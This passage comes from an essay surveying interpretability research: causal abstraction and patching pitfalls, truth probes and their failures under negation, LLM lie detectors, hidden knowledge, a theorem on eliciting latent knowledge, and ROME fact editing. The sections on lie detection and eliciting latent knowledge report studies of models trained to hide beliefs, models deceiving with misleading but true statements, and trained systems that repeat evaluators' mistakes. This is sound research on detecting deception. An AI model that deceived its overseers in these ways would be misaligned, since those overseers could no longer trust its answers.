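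Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to prefer the simpler circuit anyway: a larger system might treat the answer as an error and correct it, or the simpler circuit might give better predictions. They accept that misrepresentation seems to depend on our being able to prefer a less accurate abstraction to a more accurate one. Patching can measure how well each circuit fits, but a defender of content also needs a reason to accept a worse fit. Shea would look for that reason in what training stabilised, and Egan in what the researcher wants to explain.

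In another of their examples, which stretches the idea of implementation, $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on $D_1$. A second variable, $D_2$, computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies it. A probe would find the first pair's status in $D_1$, but patching $D_1$ would not change the output, so the circuit seems to carry that information without using it.

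But someone can describe the same circuit in other variables. Let $B_1$ be $D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. Under this translation, the circuit counts as implementing the original method. To set $B_1$ to 1, however, the experimenter must fix $D_1$ at 1 and rewire $D_2$ to compare only the last two inputs. This rewiring supplies the step that the circuit was supposed to contain. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to call this an implementation in a minimal sense, but they allow that it may explain very little.

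### Any algorithm, given a free choice of mapping

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the problem is general. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under a few further assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly, the translation can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output, and select activations that make the network output the same answer.

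They also trained such translations in practice. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a flexible non-linear translation, the algorithm's interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100 percent on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the matching task, an untrained network reached over 80 percent.

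An algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step was harder to fit. It stayed at about 50 percent even with non-linear translations, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the translation network being too small. Their proof shows that a perfect translation exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

This result is awkward for inherited content, because if a state has the content of whatever variable it implements, and it implements a variable of every algorithm, then it has far too many contents. Translations therefore need some limit, and most researchers allow only rotations and other linear maps. Some evidence supports this limit. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear translations came close to a perfect fit only after the model had learned the task, whereas the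 most flexible ones fitted it from the start. Geiger and colleagues also know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but this is weaker evidence because most searches look only for variables stored linearly.

A powerful enough translation, like a powerful enough probe, can itself compute what it is supposed to detect in the network. Sutter and colleagues make this comparison and point out that researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

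Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a translation by its predictions. If a child really compares the two pairs and then compares the results, she should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how a language model would behave on altered versions of a task. A translation fitted to one set of inputs, with no connection to how the network works, should fail such tests.

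The four-input network fails one easy test. Its formula gives the wrong answer when both pairs are unmatched and one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. For example, the input (200, 0, 1, 0) has two unmatched pairs, but $|p-q|$ is 199 and $0.99(p+q)$ is 198.99, so the network outputs 0.01, which means "disagree". The hidden units are still unequal in both pairs, as they should be, so the error comes from how the later layers combine them. The circuit describes the network perfectly when the inputs are limited to 0 and 1, but not when they can be any number. Whether the network implements the circuit therefore depends on which inputs we choose to count as part of the task.

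### States that no input produces

Every patch in the four-input network creates a hidden layer that some ordinary input also produces, since each hidden pair depends only on its own two inputs. Other interventions can create hidden layers that no input produces. For example, no input of zeros and ones sets the first two hidden units to (1, 1). If we set them to (1, 1) ourselves and leave the other two at zero, the first two units are equal, so by the translation rule the first pair is matched and the network should answer "agree". But $p$ becomes 2, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network answers "disagree". *Causal Abstraction* avoids the contradiction by defining the translation only for states that some input produces, so (1, 1) has no counterpart in the circuit from which it could inherit content.

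Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, find that unnatural states are common and give a geometrical reason. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, about 1.41$r$ from its centre. They also tested three popular methods on real models, and all three produced activations that differed from the natural ones.

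Such a state can make a false hypothesis look right. In one of their examples, a small network adds up three units and answers "A" if the total is positive. The third unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1+v_2-v_3-v_4)$. The experimenter takes the average difference between "A" and "B" activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to the "B" activation (0, 0, 1, 0). The answer changes to "A", as it would if the network used this difference to tell the classes apart. But the first two units, which normally produce the answer "A", stay at zero. The whole effect comes from the third unit, which is zero for every natural activation.

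An unnatural state needn't mislead if later weights cancel its unnatural part, since that part then can't affect the output. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. As a partial remedy, they propose a training term that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the same values. On an artificial task, it cut the measured distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99 percent. They warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the patch avoids such hidden pathways.

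Some of the evidence from earlier experiments needs the same caution. Hao and Linzen got their largest effect on BERT's verbs by reversing a component and making it four times as large, and many of the edits to Othello-GPT were meant to produce boards that no game can reach. The Othello-GPT edits are less worrying, because a hidden pathway would have to produce the right set of legal moves in many cases, not just flip one answer.

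### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a similar danger in patching part of an activation, as distributed alignment search does. A patch can change the output as if a feature had changed, but do so through a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The patched direction may get its information about the feature from a part of the activation that has no effect on the output.

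A network with three hidden numbers is enough to show how this could happen. Let a feature $f$ be 0 or 1, let the hidden state be $(f, 0, f)$, and let the output be twice the second number plus the third. In normal runs the output equals $f$ and comes entirely from the third number. The first number also equals $f$, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second number is always zero in normal runs, though changing it would change the output.

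We now patch only the average of the first two numbers, which is the same as patching along the direction (1, 1, 0). The base state for $f = 0$ is (0, 0, 0), and the source state for $f = 1$ is (1, 0, 1), where the first two numbers have an average of 0.5. Raising the base average to 0.5 without changing the difference between the two numbers gives (0.5, 0.5, 0). The output is then 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1, the same output as for $f = 1$. Swapping the base and source works just as well, so the interchange intervention accuracy is perfect, even though the patch never changes the third number, the only one the network normally relies on.

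Other researchers have disputed the argument, and Sutter and colleagues cite two replies. One possible defence is that if a patch is only meant to find a direction that controls the output, (1, 1, 0) qualifies and there is no illusion. That seems right, but it gives up the claim most researchers want to make, which is that the network stores the feature in the patched direction when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues look for the extra evidence needed to support this stronger claim, rather than concluding that patching subspaces is useless. In the three-number example, patching each number separately would provide enough evidence. Patching the first has no effect, the second has the same value in every source run, and patching the third alone changes the output.

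### Backup pathways

Patching can also make an important component look unimportant. Suppose the four-input network had two copies of its first hidden pair, and the later layers used whichever copy gave the larger difference. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), both copies give a difference of 1 and the answer is "disagree". Setting either copy to zero doesn't change the answer, because the other copy still gives a difference of 1, but setting both to zero changes the answer to "agree".

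On the base input (1, 1, 0, 0), by contrast, patching a difference of 1 into one copy alone produces "disagree". So a copy can change the output when patched in, even though removing it has no effect. Researchers call it self-repair when the rest of a network compensates for a missing component in this way, sometimes because later parts respond more strongly than before. BERT's copies of subject number at several positions in a sentence may have compensated similarly when Hao and Linzen reversed only one or two of them.

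A patch with a large effect shows that a component is sufficient to change the output in the tested cases, but not that it is necessary or the only component that can do so. This distinction matters for any claim that a model represents a fact in a particular place.

### Pearl's hierarchy and the word "represents"

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) organises such warnings using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things go together, those on the middle rung are about what happens if someone changes one of them, and those on the top rung are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Probes supply evidence for the lowest rung and patching for the middle one. Joshi and colleagues argue that claims of necessity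 belong on the top rung, and that evidence from a lower rung can't support them without further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models to see how often researchers overreach. Language models compared the wording of each claim with its method, and 53.5 percent of the 185 claims with valid scores could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure is rough, because the language models agreed only moderately with one another and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers it to 47 percent. Joshi and colleagues say it should not count as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Researchers who wrote "the circuit" and later acknowledged that there might be others were still counted as overclaiming.

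They also regard claims on the top rung as largely unverifiable in practice. That seems too pessimistic about individual cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same input with a patch and observe the result. But a rerun can't show that no other pathway would do the same job, and the researcher still has to decide what the patch should hold fixed.

Their scoring puts "encodes" and "represents" at the top level of the hierarchy, as especially strong causal claims. On this functional reading, better causal evidence could eventually justify using those words. But for the four-input network with inputs of 0 and 1, that evidence is already complete. Anyone can work out every correlation, the effect of every patch, and what would have happened on each of the sixteen inputs. All of those facts stay the same when 1 stands for a frown at the second and fourth inputs, but the content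 of the hidden state changes from "same" to "different". If "represents" means having content that can be true or false, no level of causal evidence can establish it without some further fact about what the inputs stand for.

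## Truth probes and the search for a model's beliefs

Someone has to stipulate what the numbers in the four-input network stand for, but a language model processes sentences, which its users already treat as true or false. Some researchers have therefore looked for an internal state that marks whether a sentence is true, whatever its topic. Herrmann and Levinstein picture this marker as a tag on each sentence, and they would attribute beliefs to a model that used it.

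Asking a model what it believes is no substitute for finding an internal record of what is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that a model can answer in whatever way suits its training, without using any such record.

### Probes trained on labelled sentences

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of OPT-6.7b, a language model from Meta. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about the subject it was tested on. The probes did fairly well on the subjects they hadn't been trained on.

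Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, using the vector at the end of each statement, where information from all the earlier words is available. They also got good results at first. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which were rare in the original data. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50 percent accuracy.

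| Accuracy (%) | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

The extra training included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements from the other dataset. It helped surprisingly little.

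Without the extra training, the probes scored about 40 percent on negated statements. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have done even worse. Negating a statement reverses the right answer, so a probe that was right about 82 percent of the facts would have been right about only 18 percent of their negations. Negation therefore did affect the probes' answers, but it did not reliably reverse them. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

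More negated sentences in the training data would probably help, but researchers could still train a probe only on sentences they can label with confidence. That excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims in economics. Nearly all the true sentences that remain are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe that detects either of those properties will score as well as one that detects truth.

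A probe can be accurate without detecting what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. These forecasts are good and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them, and he buys shares according to his own. Similarly, a probe may turn a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

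Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in a model's activations that separated true from false statements, and also tested whether the model used it. They asked the model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations along that direction. If the shift systematically makes the model's answers worse, that is evidence that the model was using the direction. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that the direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against a single truth direction for all sentences.

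### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels. They worried that models trained on human text would repeat human errors, and that people can't supply labels for questions they can't answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

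For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text that answered "Yes" and another that answered "No". The model processed both, and a linear probe turned the two activations into numbers $p^+$ and $p^-$, intended as the probabilities that each text is true. Before training the probe, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and did the same for "No", so that the probe would not simply detect the last word. Training then minimised the average of

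$$L = \big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when at least one of them is near 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. If $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the first term is $(0.9-0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the second is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the loss is 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

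The formula contains no information about which answers are correct. It also doesn't determine which side of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels averaged 83.7 percent.

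They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. UnifiedQA seemed to still encode the right answers while giving wrong ones.

### Other properties that flip under negation

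But negating a sentence flips other properties besides its truth. If most people would accept "Cats are mammals", most would reject "Cats are not mammals". A probe that detects popular opinion can therefore also get a low loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove this for any yes-or-no property of questions. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe gives $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Then

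$$L = \big(h-(1-(1-h))\big)^2 + \min(h,1-h)^2 = 0.$$

The property could be whether Alice would say yes, or whether the question is on an odd-numbered line of a file. The loss also has a slight bias. In the example above, reversing both of the probe's judgements gives $p^+ = 0.1$ and $p^- = 0.8$, and the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this bias in their experiments.

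The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to the language model Chinchilla and used CCS to look for probes that detected whether each review was positive. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

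In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another test, the examples in the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when a text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, yet when it was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the answer she would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

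A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. The activations therefore still carried the information about the reviews, but CCS could not pick it out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, and that CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent difference. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency.

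Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble with simpler texts. They applied CCS to LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations, and got an accuracy of 50 to 57 percent. At one layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, so it had mostly learned to detect negation. That probe was a small nonlinear network, which may have made it easier to detect negation even after the averages were subtracted, but they say they tried various methods without doing better.

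Farquhar and colleagues expect similar problems for methods that require more kinds of consistency. A model that predicts internet text would benefit from tracking what various groups and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. They also caution that the probe that seemed to detect Alice's opinion may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. Consistency is a relation among states, and relations among states do not determine what the states are about, as with the reversed faces in the four-input network.

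### How truth probes do now

These experiments tested early truth probes on models that are now several generations old. Later classifiers handle negation much better. *Truth is Universal*, which responds directly to Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, reports 94 percent accuracy on simple statements and 95 percent on more complex, realistic lies. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question assumptions behind earlier probes and propose one with more than two classes. A two-class probe has to label every statement true or false, even a rough description such as "France is hexagonal."

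The problem of other people's beliefs has lasted longer. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 of their answers. They tested whether eight existing probes would still flag the falsehoods or would mark them as true, as the character would. Many failed, especially when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted something close to this.

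Establishing that a model is lying is also hard. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it answered wrongly about a statement that it otherwise answers correctly. This definition is based on behaviour, so it can apply even if no internal state has content. But a probe could detect the instruction to deceive instead of the falsehood.

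Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used a more demanding test. He trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that they contradicted in their answers, and verified those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. When prompts led models to lie, all four detectors he tested worked better on more capable models, across 31 models of widely varying size. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only the detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney warns that the comparison partly favours this detector, because he had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

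Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because it flags only falsehoods. Berger (2026) shows in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably deceive people with statements that are misleading but not false.

### Hidden knowledge

A model can also fail to give a right answer without any sign of deceit. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models have more factual knowledge than their answers reveal. They define knowledge of a question's answer by how a scoring method ranks possible answers. If $A$ is a set of correct answers, $B$ a set of wrong ones, and $S$ the score, then

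$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,b) \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A|\times|B|},$$

where $a$ comes from $A$ and $b$ from $B$. Suppose there are two correct wordings of an answer and three wrong answers, which makes six pairs. If one correct wording scores above all the wrong answers and the other scores below them all, $K$ is 3/6, or 0.5. The model knows the answer perfectly if $K$ is 1.

An external score uses the probabilities in the model's output, and an internal score comes from a probe on its activations. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds external knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open-weight models on factual questions to be answered from memory, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge in all three models, by a relative average of 40 percent (a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5, for example).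 For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

In those cases, the researchers had to supply the correct answer so that the model could process it and the probe could score it. The model was therefore more like a student who recognises the right answer in a multiple-choice test than one who remembers it unaided. We still say that the first student knows something, though perhaps less than the second.

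The definition doesn't presuppose representational content. The researchers decide which answers are correct, as they do with part-of-speech tags, and the score only has to rank some answers above others. On the functional reading, correct answers tend to produce different activations from wrong ones, and the output doesn't fully reflect this difference.

The gap is also weak evidence for content if content is supposed to explain behaviour. The internal ranking is most surprising when the model doesn't follow it, but in those cases it does least to explain the model's answer. The ranking may affect other things, such as how the model judges an answer it is shown, but the gap alone doesn't show this. Hidden knowledge clearly meets Harding's information criterion but hasn't yet been shown to meet the use criterion.

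### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief. They accept that some theories of belief don't require an internal marker of truth. But they think examining a language model's internal states is more promising than studying its behaviour, because the behaviour is limited and researchers can inspect every activation.

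The standard of *accuracy* requires that the state be mostly right about things the model should know. It rules out states that have little to do with truth, such as one that marks whether the prompt ended in "Banana". This resembles the principle in the philosophy of interpretation that we can't make sense of people's beliefs unless we assume that many of them are true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is harder to test whether a belief is reasonable, and true beliefs do more to explain success.

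Azaria and Mitchell's probes would pass a test of accuracy alone, but they fail the standard of *coherence*. A coherent state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way, and stay consistent on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Researchers can test some of this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true. However, the experiments with CCS showed that a state can be coherent without being about truth.

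*Uniformity* means that the same way of decoding the state should work for cities, numbers and job candidates, rather than each subject having its own code. A model with a separate code for each subject might still keep track of truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would have beliefs in some sense. They require uniformity for a practical reason, since researchers want to read the state on subjects where they don't know the answers. How uniform a state is can depend on the tools available. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers for more complex sentences. If researchers could predict which layer to read for each sentence, a state that now looks scattered could count as uniform.

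The standard of *use* rules out cases like the uncle's. Suppose a model has the information that one shop sells a record player for $50 and another sells a similar one for $75, and a customer wants to save money. If researchers push the state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards "false" and the model then recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, that is evidence that it uses the state as a belief. Such tests are harder to design than tests of grammatical number, where the verb should change from "is" to "are", because the effect of a belief depends on other facts about the model. For example, an honest model and a deceitful one would both do better with true beliefs but would produce different outputs.

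The four standards together are much more demanding than any one alone, but they can still leave open what a state represents. For example, a state could track how confident experts are that a sentence is true. It would be accurate on any test set labeled by experts and about as coherent as the experts are. It could work the same way for every subject, and a model could use it to choose what to write. It would differ from a state that tracks truth only where the experts are wrong, and no test labeled by the same experts could reveal the difference.

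Herrmann and Levinstein may not mind much, because their standards are partly about what makes a state useful to the people who study it, so their proposal is easy to combine with the deflationary reading. They also regard Harding's requirement that misrepresentation be possible as redundant, since a state that represents truth can give a sentence the wrong truth value. This is correct, but it assumes that the state represents truth, which a defender of the functional reading doubts.

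### Can a next-token predictor keep track of truth?

Some critics think the search is hopeless from the start. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models string words together based on how words combine in their training text, with no reference to meaning. Shanahan grants that a model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does. But saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech, and he thinks a bare model can't itself be sensitive to whether the words it predicts are true.

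Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a goal doesn't determine the means of achieving it. They draw on decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, which treats every belief as something an agent combines with its desires to choose an action. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make money. Keeping track of what is true may likewise help a model predict the next token.

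The reply leaves open whether models keep track of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves cite work on situations where evolution would favour inaccurate beliefs, or no beliefs at all. Text poses a further difficulty because people write many false things. Knowing what flat-earthers believe helps more in predicting what one will write next than knowing the shape of the Earth. So training on text rewards keeping track of truth roughly to the extent that writers do, and it also rewards keeping track of what many kinds of writer believe. This fits with the probes that followed Alice.

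Levinstein and Herrmann also leave open whether a model's internal variables can be true or false. They say that answering this requires both experiments to find the variables and conceptual work on what it takes for a variable to be true.

### What the impossibility result proves

Developers could try to train a model to report its beliefs instead of trying to read them from its activations. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success.

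They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's model of the world. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman and wrongly calls a player offside is honest but not truthful.

One of their examples is a system that judges whether computer code is correct. During training, a human engineer evaluates its judgements on code simple enough that the engineer never makes a mistake. The system can therefore get a perfect score either by saying whether the code is correct or by saying whether the engineer would think it correct. These two policies give different answers only after training, when the system judges code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

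The proof generalises this example. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $E$ the evaluator's verdict, and $o$ what the system observes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, then in every training situation

$$\arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid o) = \arg\max_y P(E=y \mid o),$$

which means that the likeliest true answer is also the likeliest verdict. A system that aims to match $Y$ and one that aims to match $E$ therefore do equally well. If the training method has no preference among systems that do equally well, it may produce the second kind. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn to predict them, the result is worse. Every system that gets the best possible score must then repeat the mistakes, under some technical conditions on the environment.

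Several of the assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice: that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that every question has a clear meaning, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. Dropping them would therefore hardly help the developers. The most important assumption is that the training method does not favour any one system over others that perform equally well. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, but nobody knows whether they favour honest ones.

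The theorem therefore shows that feedback on behaviour can't rule out dishonesty, however accurate the feedback is during training. It doesn't show that trained systems will be dishonest, or how likely this is. It also doesn't cover methods that use a system's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. A truth probe might serve this purpose, but if the developers trained it on sentences that they could label, it may have learned to detect what they would judge true, which is the same ambiguity. To reduce the ambiguity, they would need other evidence about the probe, such as the effects of changing the state it reads.

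Friedl and colleagues try to stay neutral about AI belief, but their definition of honesty requires the system to have a model of the world that makes some answers more probable than others, so the result as they state it presupposes content. Most of the result holds without that presupposition. One can still say that training may produce a system whose answers match the evaluator's verdicts even when those verdicts are false, and the proof that two policies can score equally in training and diverge later still works. Only the claim that such a system is dishonest requires it to believe something other than what it says.

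## Editing the location of the Eiffel Tower in a model's weights

Truth probes read activations, which exist only while a model is running, so any fact that an idle model retains must be in its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used rank-one model editing, or ROME, to change such a fact. They searched for the part of a model that recalls it, then changed one weight matrix there so that the model gave a different answer. This looks like direct evidence that they found where the model stores the fact and replaced it with another.

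### Three runs of one prompt

They began with causal tracing, a relative of activation patching that runs the same prompt three times:

- In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researchers save all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer, so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
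- In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one position and layer, and let the model compute the rest.

Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability in the corrupted run with the vector $h$ restored. The total effect of the noise is $P - P_*$, and the indirect effect of $h$ is $P_{*,h} - P_*$. For example, the language model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after a prompt about the Space Needle, and 0.001 once noise hides the name. If restoring some vector raised this to 0.4, its indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43 percent of the total effect.

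Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, but the effect at this earlier site was a new finding. MLPs had the largest effect there, up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

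Meng and colleagues also restored vectors in the lowest layers while holding the later MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. The restored vectors then had little effect, so their effect must normally pass through those MLPs. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

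Since tracing leaves the weights unchanged, Meng and colleagues needed a further experiment to connect recall with storage.

### A matrix of keys and values

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the incoming vector into a longer vector, $k$. The second, $W$, turns $k$ into the vector $Wk$ that the MLP adds to the running total. Meng and colleagues treat $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value stored under it. At the end of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower and the value supplies what the model has learned about it.

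Any matrix can serve as such a store. Put many keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the desired values in $V$. The best $W$ makes $WK$ as close as possible to $V$, in the sense of least squares, which gives

$$WC = VK^{\mathsf T}, \qquad C = KK^{\mathsf T}.$$

To insert a new value $v^*$ under the key $k$, ROME looks for the matrix $W'$ that still fits the old pairs as well as possible but satisfies $W'k = v^*$ exactly. This constraint adds one term to the equation above, with an unknown vector $\lambda$:

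$$W'C = VK^{\mathsf T} + \lambda k^{\mathsf T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W' = W + \lambda (C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}.$$

Multiplying by $k$ and setting the result equal to $v^*$ gives $\lambda$, and with it the whole update:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\mathsf T}}{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}.$$

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. It can only move outputs along a single direction, from the old value towards the new one.

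Researchers still have to supply $k$, $C$ and $v^*$. They get $k$ by running the model on the subject's name after various short random texts and averaging the keys at the name's last token. They estimate $C$ from the keys the model computes on a sample of Wikipedia text. They find $v^*$ by keeping the weights fixed and searching for a vector that, when it replaces the MLP's output at "Tower", makes "Rome" probable after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The search also penalises vectors that change how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model describes the tower as.

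### A toy edit

Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix. Suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower is $k = (1, 0)$, and that later layers favour "Paris" when the first number of the value is larger and "Rome" when the second is. The old value is $(1, 0)$, so the model answers "Paris". With $v^* = (0, 1)$, the update is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

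The key $(1, 0)$ now gives $(0, 1)$, and the model answers "Rome". But a related key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, used to give $(0.8, 0.6)$ and now gives $(0, 1.4)$. Its answer has also changed from "Paris" to "Rome", because any other key $q$ receives a share of the change equal to

$$s = \frac{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}q}{k^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k},$$

which is 0.8 in this case.

The matrix $C$ can reduce this share. Suppose the sample of text contains 99 extra copies of the related key, so that $C$ becomes the identity plus $99\,qq^{\mathsf T}$. The related key now receives only about 2 percent of the change, but another key pays for it:

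| Key | Value before the edit | After, with the simple $C$ | After, with 99 extra copies of (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.78, 0.62) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.30, −0.30) |

The key $(0, 1)$ now leads to "Paris" instead of "Rome". The update changes the outputs for keys that are common in the sample less than the outputs for rare ones, whatever the keys stand for.

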